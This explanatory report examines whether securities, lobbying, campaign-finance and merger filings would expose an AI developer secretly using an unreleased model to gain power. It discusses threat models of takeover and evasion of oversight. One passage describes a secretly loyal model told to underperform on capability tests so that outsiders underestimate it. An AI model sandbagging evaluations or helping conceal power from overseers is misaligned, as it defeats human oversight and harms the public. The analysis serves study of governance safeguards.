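# Whether securities, lobbying, campaign-finance and merger rules would reveal an AI developer using a secret lead to gain power

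## What an unreleased AI lead is and which rules might record its use

An unreleased AI lead is an advantage in AI capability that a developer has inside the company but has not made available or announced. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI train and test large models and sell access to some of them. Their staff can use a model before any customer sees it. If the internal model is much stronger than anything on sale, the developer has, for a while, a tool that no outsider can use. It could use that time to make money, win over governments or buy other firms.

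Few laws deal with this situation directly, and those that do are recent. But companies that trade shares, lobby, fund campaigns or take over other businesses leave records under much older rules, which legislators wrote to address stock fraud, corruption, foreign propaganda and monopoly. Whether those records would reveal a developer secretly using a lead to gain power depends on what each rule requires people to record and who reads the records.

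### Internal deployment and the gap behind it

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use only by the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this from development, when a system is not yet operational. An internally deployed system performs tasks and produces value, but only inside the company. Internal deployment can last a few weeks before the developer releases the system, or it can be permanent.

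A gap between the best internal model and the best public one can open simply because testing takes time. It can also open when both are built on the same underlying model. Kwon and Casper describe two kinds of system that customers don't get: "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and which developers keep for their own research, and internal systems with permission to run code on company servers or launch training runs. The gap can also widen over time, because a developer can use its strongest model to help build the next one.

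Some gaps between a company's internal and released models are deliberate. Stix and colleagues expect companies to cut back external deployment for competitive reasons, because a firm that automates its own AI research gains more from keeping the system than from selling it. Companies may also withhold models for safety. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported a debate at both companies over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An outsider would have trouble telling whether a developer was withholding a model for safety or to gain an advantage.

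The best current example of an unreleased lead comes from Anthropic. On December 4, 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which reports measurements of the company's models, including some it had not released. It scores capability on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, gives a score of 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale, and scores of 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 for three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model, the strongest that Anthropic has deployed internally, leads Fable 5.2 by 6.9 points, while two earlier public releases, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, were 4.7 points apart. The gap between each internal model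 and the best-scoring Claude release of the same month grew from 1.2 points in August to 4.4 in September and 6.9 in November, though three readings are too few to establish a trend.

One commenter replying to *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland 2026) estimated that Anthropic's public models were two to three months behind its internal ones, and that at a recent pace of two points a month, the present gap amounts to about three and a half months. This is only a forum user's arithmetic, but it gives a rough sense of how quickly a record would have to arrive.

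A gap between a company's own models is also different from a lead over its rivals. OpenAI's best public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 176.4 on the same scale, though Anthropic tested it in its public configuration and Claude in the best internal one. OpenAI also has an unreleased November model, for which Anthropic has no score. A developer may therefore have a large unreleased lead over every model on the market without knowing whether it is ahead of its rivals' unreleased models.

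These numbers are public because the companies chose to publish them. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) notes that Anthropic had also disclosed an unreleased system, which it called Model 2, in August. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that publishing OpenAI's internal measurements took some consideration because they show competitors where the company stands. A developer that chooses not to publish is a harder case because, according to Kwon and Casper, internal use produces no outside signals of its own.

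### Three ways to turn the gap into power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) lists exclusive access to very strong AI as one of three risk factors for a small group seizing power. Its most dramatic scenarios involve autonomous weapons and the hacking of military systems, which no company filing would reveal, but it also describes uses closer to ordinary business and politics. The paper is about AI systems that surpass top human experts, so a smaller lead would presumably give a developer less power.

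Trading in financial markets is the most direct way to turn a lead into money. A developer could use its internal model as an analyst that reads public information faster and better than other investors do. By a standard approximation that the investment researcher Richard Grinold published in 1989, a portfolio's risk-adjusted return is roughly IC × √N, where IC is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes and N is the number of independent bets in a year. With a correlation of only 0.02, a hundred bets give a risk-adjusted return of 0.2, which is poor, and ten thousand give 2, which is exceptional. Forethought expects AI companies to be able to run millions of copies of a human-level system by 2030, so a lead might be most profitable when used to make many small bets. The formula overstates the likely return, because truly independent bets are scarce and large orders move prices. A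 developer could also trade on the lead itself. If it knows that its next product will do the work of some software company, it can bet against that company's shares before the announcement.

Money can buy influence over officials and elections through lobbyists, donations and advertising, but a strong model would also do much of the work itself. It could draft bills and briefing papers, work out which legislators are open to persuasion and on what grounds, and write a different message for each group of voters. Forethought mentions political strategy, propaganda and the search for legal weak points in constitutional safeguards. The developer could also offer an agency early access to the model, or tell a minister what is coming, which gives both a reason to stay on good terms with the only company that can do so.

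Acquisitions can turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. A developer that can foresee what its next model will make scarce, such as electricity supply, chip designs, laboratories or specialised data, can buy those assets before their prices reflect that scarcity. It can also buy a start-up whose research might have closed the gap. It can gain influence and information through a minority stake instead of a takeover, or make a licence-and-hire deal, in which it licenses a start-up's technology and hires its staff but leaves the company formally independent. Money is no longer the obvious obstacle. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, and a listed company can also pay for acquisitions in its own shares.

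### The rules and who reads the records

The main United States federal rules that bear on these activities are as follows.

| Regime | Original purpose | Trigger | Who sees the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports to investors | Let investors judge what a security is worth | Regular reporting dates and certain major events, once a company is an issuer with public reporting duties | Public |
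| Insider-trading law | Stop unfair trading on material nonpublic information | The ban itself triggers no report; company insiders report trades in their own firm's shares | Public for insiders' reports; regulators for investigations |
| Reports of large holdings | Warn of possible takeovers and show what big funds own | A large stake in a listed company, or a large managed portfolio | Mostly public |
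| Market surveillance | Catch manipulation and insider trading | Orders and trades in listed securities | Regulators, exchanges and brokers |
| Lobbying register | Show who pays to influence the federal government | Paid lobbying of legislators or covered officials | Public |
| Foreign-agent register | Expose propaganda and political work for foreign interests | Political or publicity work in the US for a foreign principal | Public |
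| Campaign-finance reports | Deter corruption and inform voters | Contributions and spending in federal elections | Public |
| Premerger notification | Let antitrust agencies examine large deals before they close | A planned purchase of shares or assets above a set size | Antitrust agencies, in confidence |

An issuer is a company whose securities are sold to investors. Material nonpublic information is information not yet public that a reasonable investor would consider important. The first row of the table applies very differently to a developer once it goes public. Anthropic now has to report regularly to investors, as does SpaceX, which CBS News says went public in June. A developer that stays private generally files no such reports, however strong its models are.

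The distinction in the last column between public and regulator-only records matters. Anyone can read a public record and compare it with others without permission, but the filer usually controls the wording and has to supply only what the form requires. Regulator-only records can be far more detailed. Surveillance data include individual orders, and a premerger filing can include a company's internal documents about the deal. But few people can read these records, each agency looks for violations of its own statute, and confidentiality rules limit what it can share. An agency's merger lawyer who noticed something odd about a developer's acquisitions would not have the developer's trading records readily available.

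### A test for detection

It is easy to point at a form and conclude that somebody would have noticed. To work as a detector of an unreleased lead, a rule has to do five things:

1. It must cause a record to exist at all.
2. The record must stand out from the mass of similar ones.
3. Someone must be able to tie it to the developer, and not merely to a fund, a law firm or a shell company.
4. It must point to AI as the cause, and specifically to AI better than what the public can use.
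5. All this must happen in time to matter, before the developer has locked in its gains.

A rule must meet all five requirements to detect the use of a secret lead. To take invented figures, if a rule had an 80% chance of meeting each one, given that it had met those before it, the chance of detection would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the chance of identifying the cause were only 10% and the others stayed at 80%, the chance of detection would fall to about 4%. A rule with excellent coverage can therefore still be unlikely to detect such use. Several rules together might do better if somebody compares their records.

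Identifying the cause is the least familiar requirement, and a case that didn't involve AI shows why it is difficult. In February 2020, roughly a week before the pandemic crash began, Richard Burr, then chairman of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, sold shares worth between about $630,000 and $1.7 million in one day. A 2012 law requires senators to report their trades, so there was a record with his name on it. The sale's size and date made it stand out, and journalists found it within weeks. But the record didn't show why he sold. Burr said he had relied on public news reports, while critics suspected he had used confidential briefings. The Justice Department investigated and closed the case without charges, and the Securities and Exchange Commission later ended its own inquiry without action.

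The same problem would be worse with a developer's records. Good trading results could come from an unreleased model, a released one, talented staff or luck. Lobbying on AI policy wouldn't set the developer apart, because every AI company does it. Investigators in the Burr case knew which briefings to ask about, but someone looking at a developer's trades might not know that the unreleased model existed.

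### Detecting wrongdoing and detecting power

The Burr inquiries examined whether someone had broken the law. That may often be the wrong question for an unreleased lead, because most of the conduct described above could be legal. Companies may invest based on better analysis, lobby, pay for political advertising within the rules, and buy other businesses. A developer could do all of these with the help of a model nobody else has, and become far more powerful without committing an offence.

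Disclosure rules therefore have an advantage over prohibitions as detectors. A prohibition, such as insider-trading law, produces evidence mainly when someone suspects a violation. An investigator who looks into a run of profitable trades and finds only very good forecasting will close the file, probably without publishing anything, even though an observer worried about power would want to know about the forecasting. Disclosure rules, such as those behind lobbying registers and campaign-finance reports, apply to lawful and unlawful conduct alike. But these records show only the activity, so the reader still has to guess at the capability behind it.

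Secrecy is also weak evidence of bad intent. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the aim was to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is an ordinary commercial reason and plausibly the true one, but a developer with worse plans could give the same reason.

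## Three views on whether the filings would reveal it

How visible a developer's use of a secret AI lead would be depends largely on how much outside help the developer would need. One view is that nobody gains power on a large scale without investors, sellers, brokers and politicians, and that dealing with them leaves records. A more pessimistic view is that very capable AI could do the work of the people who would otherwise leave those records. Others think that company filings would show only part of what a developer was doing, and that developers should report their internal use of AI directly. Few authors have discussed the filings specifically. Most were writing about corporate disclosure or AI risk in general, and some support more than one of these views.

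### Power leaves records

No published work appears to argue this view in full, but its parts are familiar. The strongest version is roughly as follows.

A model in a data centre gives its developer no power over anyone until someone outside the company sells the developer shares, accepts its takeover offer, takes its donation or votes for its bill. These people and firms keep records that the developer doesn't control. A broker logs the order. The seller of a business hires lawyers and bankers, who need to know who is paying. A legislator's staff know who came to see them, and rival lobbyists often find out. Some of these counterparties must file reports of their own, and most could talk to a journalist. The developer can keep quiet about its model, but it has much less control over what its counterparties say.

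Secrecy also gets harder as more people take part. If each of n people who know something has a chance p of speaking up, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an invented p of 2%, the chance for a hundred people is about 87%. Large undertakings have usually needed many more people than that. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, mentions that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. But the American public learned of the project only when the first bomb fell on Japan, because most of the workers didn't know what they were building. So n should count only the people who understand what is going on, and there can be far fewer of them than there are people on the payroll.

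Forethought mainly argues against this view but accepts that a version of it holds today. Building a serious military force still takes many people a long time, so Forethought expects that others would notice a private army and shut it down well before it could challenge a national one.

The best-developed published support concerns company reports to investors. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) calls the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) reporting system "one of the few proven systems for assessing corporate risk at scale". Congress created the system after the 1929 crash. Listed companies file annual and quarterly reports and must report certain major events within four business days. Much of what they report depends on whether it is material to investors. The paper argues that this reporting turns a company's private knowledge into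 public facts that auditors, banks, journalists and securities lawyers can check and use, and that investors then charge well-run companies less for capital than badly run ones.

Strauss and colleagues use the SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity as their model for AI disclosure. It requires a listed company to report a material cyberattack within four business days, and to describe every year how it manages such risks. The SEC issued staff guidance in 2011 and a formal statement in 2018 before adopting the rule. Strauss and colleagues think the rule has worked because companies now report attacks faster and in a more comparable way. But they cite the rule itself as evidence, and it can't show what companies did afterwards. Cyberattacks are also an easier case than a developer quietly using its own model to build a secret lead, because there is always an attacker outside the company who knows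 about the attack and can reveal it. In November 2023, for example, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack.

The paper's own data on AI are less encouraging. They cover 7,856 event-driven reports about AI, which 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. A small language model sorted the 7,440 reports with readable text by tone, and rated about 67% as positive, 18% as negative and 15% as neutral. This doesn't prove that companies held back bad news, since nobody knows what a complete record would have looked like. Still, the reports dealt almost entirely with commercial matters such as licences, computing contracts and financial results, and companies filed many of them under a voluntary heading for other events. The largest technology companies filed few, with 14 from Amazon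 and 10 from Microsoft. A developer with a secret lead has good news that it would rather not announce, and little in this pattern suggests that the existing forms would reveal it.

Strauss and colleagues also explain how AI companies could grow so large while staying private, and so outside this system. Before 2012, a company generally had to start reporting once it had 500 shareholders of record. The JOBS Act of 2012 raised the threshold to 2,000, or 500 who fall short of the income or wealth test for "accredited" investors, and excluded employees who received their shares as pay from the count. A vehicle that pools many people's money can count as a single shareholder. When Strauss and colleagues were writing in October 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were both private, and together with xAI they had raised more than $50 billion of venture capital that year. Anthropic has since entered the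 system through a Nasdaq listing in November 2026, reported by CBS News. By then it had developed several generations of models without filing an annual report with the SEC.

OpenAI was private, but the argument about counterparties still holds up quite well in its case. When OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy chips from AMD, a listed chipmaker, AMD had to tell its investors. Its report disclosed that OpenAI had received the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares if the deal met certain milestones. Strauss and colleagues complain that such financing is opaque, and the report didn't explain OpenAI's plans. But the public did learn from it about a potentially very large shareholding that OpenAI itself had no duty to report.

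These authors defend disclosure as a check on corporate conduct and want more of it, but they don't claim that it would reveal hidden capabilities that give a developer a secret lead. They want companies to report an AI failure or change that has a meaningful effect on operations, customers, compliance or financial results. A new model that works very well inside the company wouldn't obviously qualify. In a shorter article, *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) go further. They contrast a story about runaway superintelligence with one about companies chasing profit and market share, and say that only the second belongs in corporate filings.

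Another proposal from Strauss and colleagues comes closer. It would add a standing section on AI to the annual report, in which a company explains how it uses AI in its products and operations, how AI fits into its strategy, and who oversees it. If a developer ran its trading or acquisitions on an unreleased model, an honest answer would be very informative. But they want the section to show investors the business implications without unnecessary detail, and a company could probably do that in general terms. They cite an analysis in which 56% of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk in their annual reports, and separate academic work that found the discussion of such risks superficial.

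US regulators have made the broader claim that existing law already applies to AI. The Federal Trade Commission and three other federal bodies said so in a joint statement in April 2023, and Lina Khan, then the commission's chair, said that there was no AI exemption to the laws on the books. The SEC has acted on similar reasoning. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. But these regulators were defending their power to punish discrimination, fraud and other familiar wrongs, and a law can cover conduct without revealing it. The SEC's two cases also involved firms that overstated their use of AI, while a developer with a secret lead would be understating what it had.

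80,000 Hours gives some support to the political half of the argument, which it lists among the objections to its own concerns. It says that people who have power today, including voters, civil society and the media in democracies, will try hard to keep it, and that existing institutions might be enough to stop a newcomer, but they have to be able to tell what is going on. So this argument can't show that the records would work, because it assumes working records or some substitute.

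### AI could remove the people who leave the records

Stix and colleagues make the fullest case for pessimism. They argue that a company, or a few people inside it, could use an internal "intelligence explosion" to accumulate power undetected. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements faster. Some steps in the argument are better supported than others.

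| Step | Support in the paper | What outsiders might still see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer uses its best model to automate AI research, and each new model speeds up work on the next | Argument, with citations and a worked example | Hints from staff, hiring and later products |
| The gains come almost entirely from better software, so the developer needs little extra hardware | Citations to other work | No sudden rise in chip orders or construction |
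| Outsiders get no warning until the systems are very advanced | Inference from the missing hardware signal | Leaks, and any financial or political activity |
| The company turns its AI workforce into economic dominance | Argument from the advantages of AI workers over human ones, with citations | Revenue, market share and failing rivals |
| Regulators and organised labour can't hold it back | Argument, with a citation for the slowness of regulation | Public disputes over the company's power |
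| A small group uses the AI against an elected government, without the usual helpers or paper trail | Assumption inside a hypothetical scenario | Anything that still requires an outsider to act |

Of the two points that matter most here, the one about hardware is better supported. Outsiders currently follow AI progress partly by watching who is buying chips and building data centres. If a developer made its next models much better by improving its algorithms on computers it already had, those observers would see little change. Stix and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that software alone could produce an explosion in capability, and they argue only that this may happen, not that it will. Even if it did, and people who monitor hardware missed it, people who monitor share purchases might still notice the developer buying shares.

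The claim that this power would go undetected is also in some tension with the claim that it would be enormous. In the paper's scenario, productive capacity is concentrated to a degree without precedent in economic history, and companies could beat human-run businesses in almost any sector. That would be hard to overlook. On the most charitable reading, the developer first becomes very capable in secret, then starts to use that capability openly, and by then everyone notices but nobody can do much about it. In that case, accurate filings could still arrive too late.

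Their worked example uses algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much computing a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. They assume it now improves threefold a year, and suppose that an internal AI system raises this to ninefold. The company would then make a normal year's progress in six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles it. Tripling would mean a 27-fold improvement each year, and a normal year's progress in four months. Even at double speed, the reporting lag matters. A large listed company has about 40 days after the end of a quarter to file its quarterly report. If the faster research began on the first day of the quarter, the developer would have made between eight and nine months of ordinary progress by the time the report came out.

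The claim about human intermediaries is more directly relevant to filings but less well supported. Stix and colleagues describe an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their company's next model. They say that traditional corporate abuse usually needs human intermediaries and leaves paper trails, whereas this group could use the model to write persuasive material, exploit people's psychological weaknesses and run complicated schemes. They cite no evidence for the contrast. It is plausible for some kinds of work, partly because, as Forethought notes, employees can refuse orders or become whistleblowers, and leaders who replace them with obedient AI systems remove that check. If each person who understands the plan has a 2% chance of speaking up, the same invented figure as before, cutting their number from a hundred to five lowers the chance of exposure from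 about 87% to about 10%.

But AI can replace some of these people much more easily than others. The developer can give the work of its own analysts, programmers, speechwriters and strategists to a model, but it still has to deal with brokers, sellers and election candidates. However well a model picks shares or takeover targets, someone has to execute the order and the target's owners have to agree to sell. Most of the records in question come from these outside dealings. Lobbying may be a partial exception, because the duty to register depends in part on what paid staff do, and a company might need fewer of them.

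80,000 Hours describes a campaign in which AI tailors its approach to each member of Congress, offering money and expert AI help for their re-election. The tailoring could leave no public trace, but the money would leave one, at least if it went through channels that the law requires people to report. 80,000 Hours isn't sure how well such persuasion would work, since people may already be fairly good at resisting it.

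Leaders could also mislead anyone who tested the model directly. Forethought suggests that they might instruct a secretly loyal model to do badly on capability tests, so that outsiders would underestimate it. If that worked, even an investigator with every filing and permission to test the model might conclude that the developer had no lead. This would require much more advanced and deceptive systems than a developer would need to trade well or plan acquisitions.

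Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 AI laws and bills to see whether terms such as "deploy" could cover internal use, but they didn't examine securities, lobbying, campaign-finance or merger rules. Their paper gives good reasons to worry that nobody would see the capability grow, but leaves open whether existing records would show what the developer did with it.

### Filings would hold fragments, so ask developers directly

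A merger filing might show that a developer had bought an energy company, and a lobbying report might show that it had lobbied on electricity legislation. Neither would show that an unreleased model had chosen the company and written the legislation. Someone could connect the filings only if they already suspected the link. On this view, it makes more sense to ask the developer what its internal systems can do and what it uses them for.

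The test for detection in the previous section helps explain the attraction of a direct report. In its less favourable example, the small chance of identifying the cause cut a record's chance of success to about 4%. The chances for different records aren't independent, because identifying the cause from any of them depends mostly on knowing, or guessing, that the unreleased model exists. If the chances were independent, twenty records would have a 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%, chance of at least one success. But if there is only a 10% chance that investigators know or guess that the model exists, no number of filings can raise the chance of detection above 10%. A direct report would tell them, and might also make the existing filings much more useful.

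Kwon and Casper explain why regulators lack this knowledge. An internal model has no customers or outside researchers to report on it. They add that the problem can become circular, because a regulator may be able to demand information only from companies or systems that the law covers, but may need that information to find out whether the law covers them. They contrast AI with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit trial plans to the regulator before testing a drug on people.

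Kwon and Casper also say that insiders may be the only reliable source on violations, but they are discussing only AI regulation there. A developer that broke an AI safety law inside its own offices might leave no outside evidence, whereas if it failed to report a share purchase, the broker or the seller might expose it. Kwon and Casper set out several ways to give regulators more information and discuss the drawbacks of each, without advocating a particular one.

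Stix and colleagues belong here as well as among the pessimists, because they make recommendations. They want developers, before deploying a system internally, to tell selected staff and government agencies what it can do, who may use it and under what conditions. They would give the general public only an outline, partly to avoid encouraging a race between companies. They address their recommendations to companies and leave compulsory rules for later work.

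Forethought asks for something closer to a record of who is using a developer's AI systems, for what purposes, and with how much computing power. The developer would share this record with trusted outsiders and publish a redacted version. If someone had assigned a large share of the company's computers to an unexplained financial or political project, the record could show it directly, and outsiders would not have to infer it from trades or donations. 80,000 Hours also lists compulsory transparency about AI capabilities and uses among the policies that might help. California and New York now require large developers to report on some of the risks from internal use.

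Even with good information about usage, a bid for power could be hard to recognise. Forethought notes that some of the misuse it fears shades into lawful activities such as lobbying, and that some patterns might appear only over many sessions with a model. A company's own reviewers might miss these patterns even though they can read the requests, so an outsider with a quarterly lobbying form has little chance of spotting them.

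The obvious objection is that the developer would write the reports. A company that wanted to hide its use of a model from its rivals or the government would have good reason to describe it vaguely, and one planning something worse could lie. Ordinary filings have an advantage because some come from counterparties with no interest in protecting the developer. Giving the information to governments also carries a risk. 80,000 Hours warns that closer oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

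### What would settle the disagreement

The writers disagree partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind. Strauss and O'Reilly treat AI as a commercial technology with commercial risks. A company with a modest lead in such a technology would still need a large staff and many business partners, and its advantage would probably show up in its results. Forethought is writing about systems that surpass the best human experts, which would let a much smaller group do much more. A reader could consistently trust the filings in the first situation and distrust them in the second, but an outsider might not know which situation a developer was in.

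The rest depends on what particular rules require and how people use the resulting records:

1. Does a developer have to tell investors that it has a much stronger model than any it sells?
2. Is it illegal for a developer to trade on what it knows about its own unreleased model?
3. If it did trade, would brokers, exchanges or regulators notice, and could they tell who was behind the trades?
4. Would lobbying and foreign-agent registers show whom the developer was trying to influence, even if AI did most of the work?
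5. Would campaign-finance reports show where its political money came from and went, and would they do so before people voted?
6. Would merger notification catch minority stakes and licence-and-hire deals as well as ordinary takeovers?
7. Would anyone put these records together before the developer had locked in its gains?
8. Would direct reports on internal AI use work better, given that developers would write them?
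9. How far should anyone rely on the existing filings as a warning?

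## Whether a developer must tell investors about an unreleased model

US securities law requires a company with publicly traded shares to disclose set topics at set times, and lets it keep quiet about most other things. The required topics don't include whether the company has a better AI model than the ones it sells. It would therefore have to tell investors about such a model only if a more general topic covered it, or if staying silent would make something the company had already said misleading.

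### What the forms cover

Before a company first sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. The main part is the prospectus, which investors receive. The company then files regular reports, plus a Form 8-K after certain events. Regulation S-K lists most of what these filings must contain, and three of its items could cover an unreleased model.

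Item 101 requires a company to describe its business, including the status of efforts to develop new or enhanced products, if that is material to understanding the company. Before a 2020 rewrite, the product-development part covered only products the company had made public, and it expressly exempted companies from revealing anything that would hurt their competitive position. The current text has no such exemption but leaves more to the company's judgment. A model that the company never plans to sell may not count as a product.

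Under Item 105, the company lists the main risks of investing in it. A commercial lead is good news for investors, so it doesn't naturally belong on that list, but the dangers of a very capable model might.

Item 303 of Regulation S-K is the rule most likely to require disclosure. Management must discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income, whether favourable or unfavourable. If executives expect an internal model to raise next year's sales sharply, that is probably a known trend. But they could write that they expect better models to increase demand, without saying that one is already running. If the model mainly speeds up research, they might reasonably decide that its effect on revenue is too uncertain to report.

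| Document | Deadline | What could bring in an unreleased model | What can stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration statement (Form S-1) | Before the public sale | Business, risks and known trends | Technical details and anything immaterial |
| Annual report (Form 10-K) | 60 days after year-end for the largest established issuers, 90 for new ones | The same topics | The same |
| Quarterly report (Form 10-Q) | 40 or 45 days after each of the first three quarters | Material changes in results, trends and risks | Anything that hasn't changed materially |
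| Event report (Form 8-K) | Usually four business days | A major contract, a large acquisition or a material cyberattack | Training a model or using it internally, which are not events on the list |
| Notice of a private share sale (Form D) | 15 days after the first sale | Nothing | Almost everything about the business |

Materiality depends partly on the size of the company. For an uncertain event, courts weigh its probability against its magnitude. A hypothetical 30% chance of adding 20% to a company's value, for example, is worth about 6% of that value, and most investors would want to know about it. But *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of just under $17 billion, 1% of which is about $170 million. That sum might barely affect Anthropic's value, but it would pay for a lot of political advertising. A larger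 developer can therefore do more without its actions becoming material to investors, although SEC staff warn companies against relying on any fixed percentage.

Money is harder to hide in a company's accounts than an unreleased model. If a listed developer made billions of dollars by trading, it would have to include the gains in its income and the holdings among its assets, and an auditor would check both. Readers of the accounts would see that the company had become a very successful investor, but not that a model had picked the investments.

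They might also see it later than they do now. In September 2025 President Trump called for companies to report every six months instead of every quarter, and the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said the commission would propose a rule change. If large companies could report half-yearly and still had 40 days to file, something that happened on January 1 might not appear until about August 9. A developer whose research ran at double speed, as in the earlier example from Stix and colleagues, would have made more than fourteen months of ordinary progress by then.

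### Why silence is usually lawful

The main Supreme Court precedent, *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), concerned a company that hid good news. Basic, a manufacturer, publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger while it was in talks with a company that later bought it for $46 a share. Shareholders sued because they had sold for less in the meantime. The Court ruled that merger talks could be material before the two sides had agreed on a price. But it said that silence isn't misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose, and that "no comment" generally counts as silence. An AI company that refuses to discuss its internal models therefore faces much less legal risk than one that falsely denies having a better model than it has released.

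In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Court went further and held unanimously that investors can't sue over a "pure omission" under Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the general anti-fraud rule that deals with misleading statements. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored fuel oil, including a high-sulphur type that a coming international shipping rule would make much less useful, but it didn't discuss the rule in its reports. When it later announced a fall in storage contracts, its shares dropped about 41%, and an investor argued that Item 303 had required a warning. Under the Court's ruling, investors have to point to a statement that the omission made misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake, who tells a half-truth if he tells his parents only that he had dessert, but not if he says nothing.

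After *Macquarie*, the SEC can still punish a company that ignores Item 303, but companies no longer face one of the main threats from private investors, who bring many more cases than the SEC does. Investors can still sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if a registration statement leaves out a material fact that the rules require, even if the company said nothing on the subject. The pressure to disclose is therefore strongest when a company goes public and weaker in the years afterwards. It returns if the company registers more shares, for example to pay for a takeover.

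A developer may also keep quiet while it uses what it knows to decide what to buy. In November 1963 Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled an extraordinarily rich ore sample in Ontario, kept the result secret and spent months buying the surrounding land. When the SEC sued, a federal appeals court condemned insiders for trading on the secret result, but it accepted that the company had a good business reason to delay the announcement. A developer that foresaw a shortage of electricity or laboratories could make a similar argument for buying them quietly.

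Stock exchanges have a broader rule. Nasdaq tells its companies to announce material information promptly, and its guidance mentions new products and discoveries. The same guidance lets a company wait if it can keep the matter confidential and an announcement would harm its plans. A developer with a secret model could probably meet both conditions. Nasdaq can halt trading or start to remove a company's shares from the exchange if the company breaks the rule, but investors generally can't sue over a breach.

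In the EU and UK, by contrast, an issuer must publish inside information as soon as possible unless it meets conditions for delay, which include having a legitimate interest in waiting and keeping the information secret. An issuer that delays must tell the regulator afterwards. That would leave a record of the decision to withhold the information, but only once the information was out. These rules wouldn't apply to an American developer listed only in New York.

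### What private developers can withhold

When a private company sells shares to wealthy or institutional investors, it typically files a Form D, which lists little more than the names of its executives and the size of the offering. The anti-fraud rules still apply, so it can't lie to those investors. A company that grants its staff more than $10 million of shares in a year must also give them financial statements and a list of risks. Large investors can demand much more by contract. A few of them may learn about an unreleased model long before anyone else, but they usually sign confidentiality agreements and would profit from keeping the lead secret.

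OpenAI is still in this position. In May it filed confidential paperwork for a listing, but it later said it didn't expect to go public until 2027 (Primack 2026, *Anthropic files for its IPO*). By late October it was reportedly raising another $30 billion privately, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

When a company files confidentially, the SEC can read its draft before the public can. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a draft registration statement, but the public couldn't read it until October 26, 147 days later. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company must publish its registration statement and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. So if OpenAI has described its internal models in a draft, SEC staff may already have read about them, but their job is only to check whether the document informs investors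 properly.

A developer's business partners can disclose some of what the developer does not. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June, before Anthropic, and had to publish a prospectus. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, SpaceX's filing revealed a computing contract between Anthropic and xAI, reportedly worth $1.25 billion a month, while Anthropic's filing was still confidential. The contract shows how much computing a developer can use, but not much about how good its best model is.

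### Model 2 and the prospectus

Anthropic's 2026 disclosures are the best available test of this, because the company described its unreleased AI in both a safety report and documents for investors.

Anthropic revealed in the August safety report that it had developed two successors to Claude Mythos 5, its strongest model at the time, according to SiliconANGLE. It called them Model 1 and Model 2. Staff used Model 2, the better of the two, heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work (tasks a model carries out largely by itself), according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Model 2 brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than Mythos had brought earlier in the year. Anthropic had no plans to release it, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to sell.

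This information is unusually useful to anyone worried about a secret lead, because it establishes that a stronger model exists and that people inside the company rely on it. It reveals less about how they use the model, since "agentic work" could cover almost anything. Anthropic also admitted that it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a generally favourable review, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic revealed a lot that it "did not have to disclose". He adds a condition that applies to any voluntary report, which is that the company isn't quietly leaving out the worst parts.

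The prospectus appeared at least eight weeks later. It deals with unreleased AI partly through a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in a single year, automation plausibly accounts for much of the gain, and the trend seems likely to produce still faster progress. Zinner also compared three versions of the paragraph on this subject.

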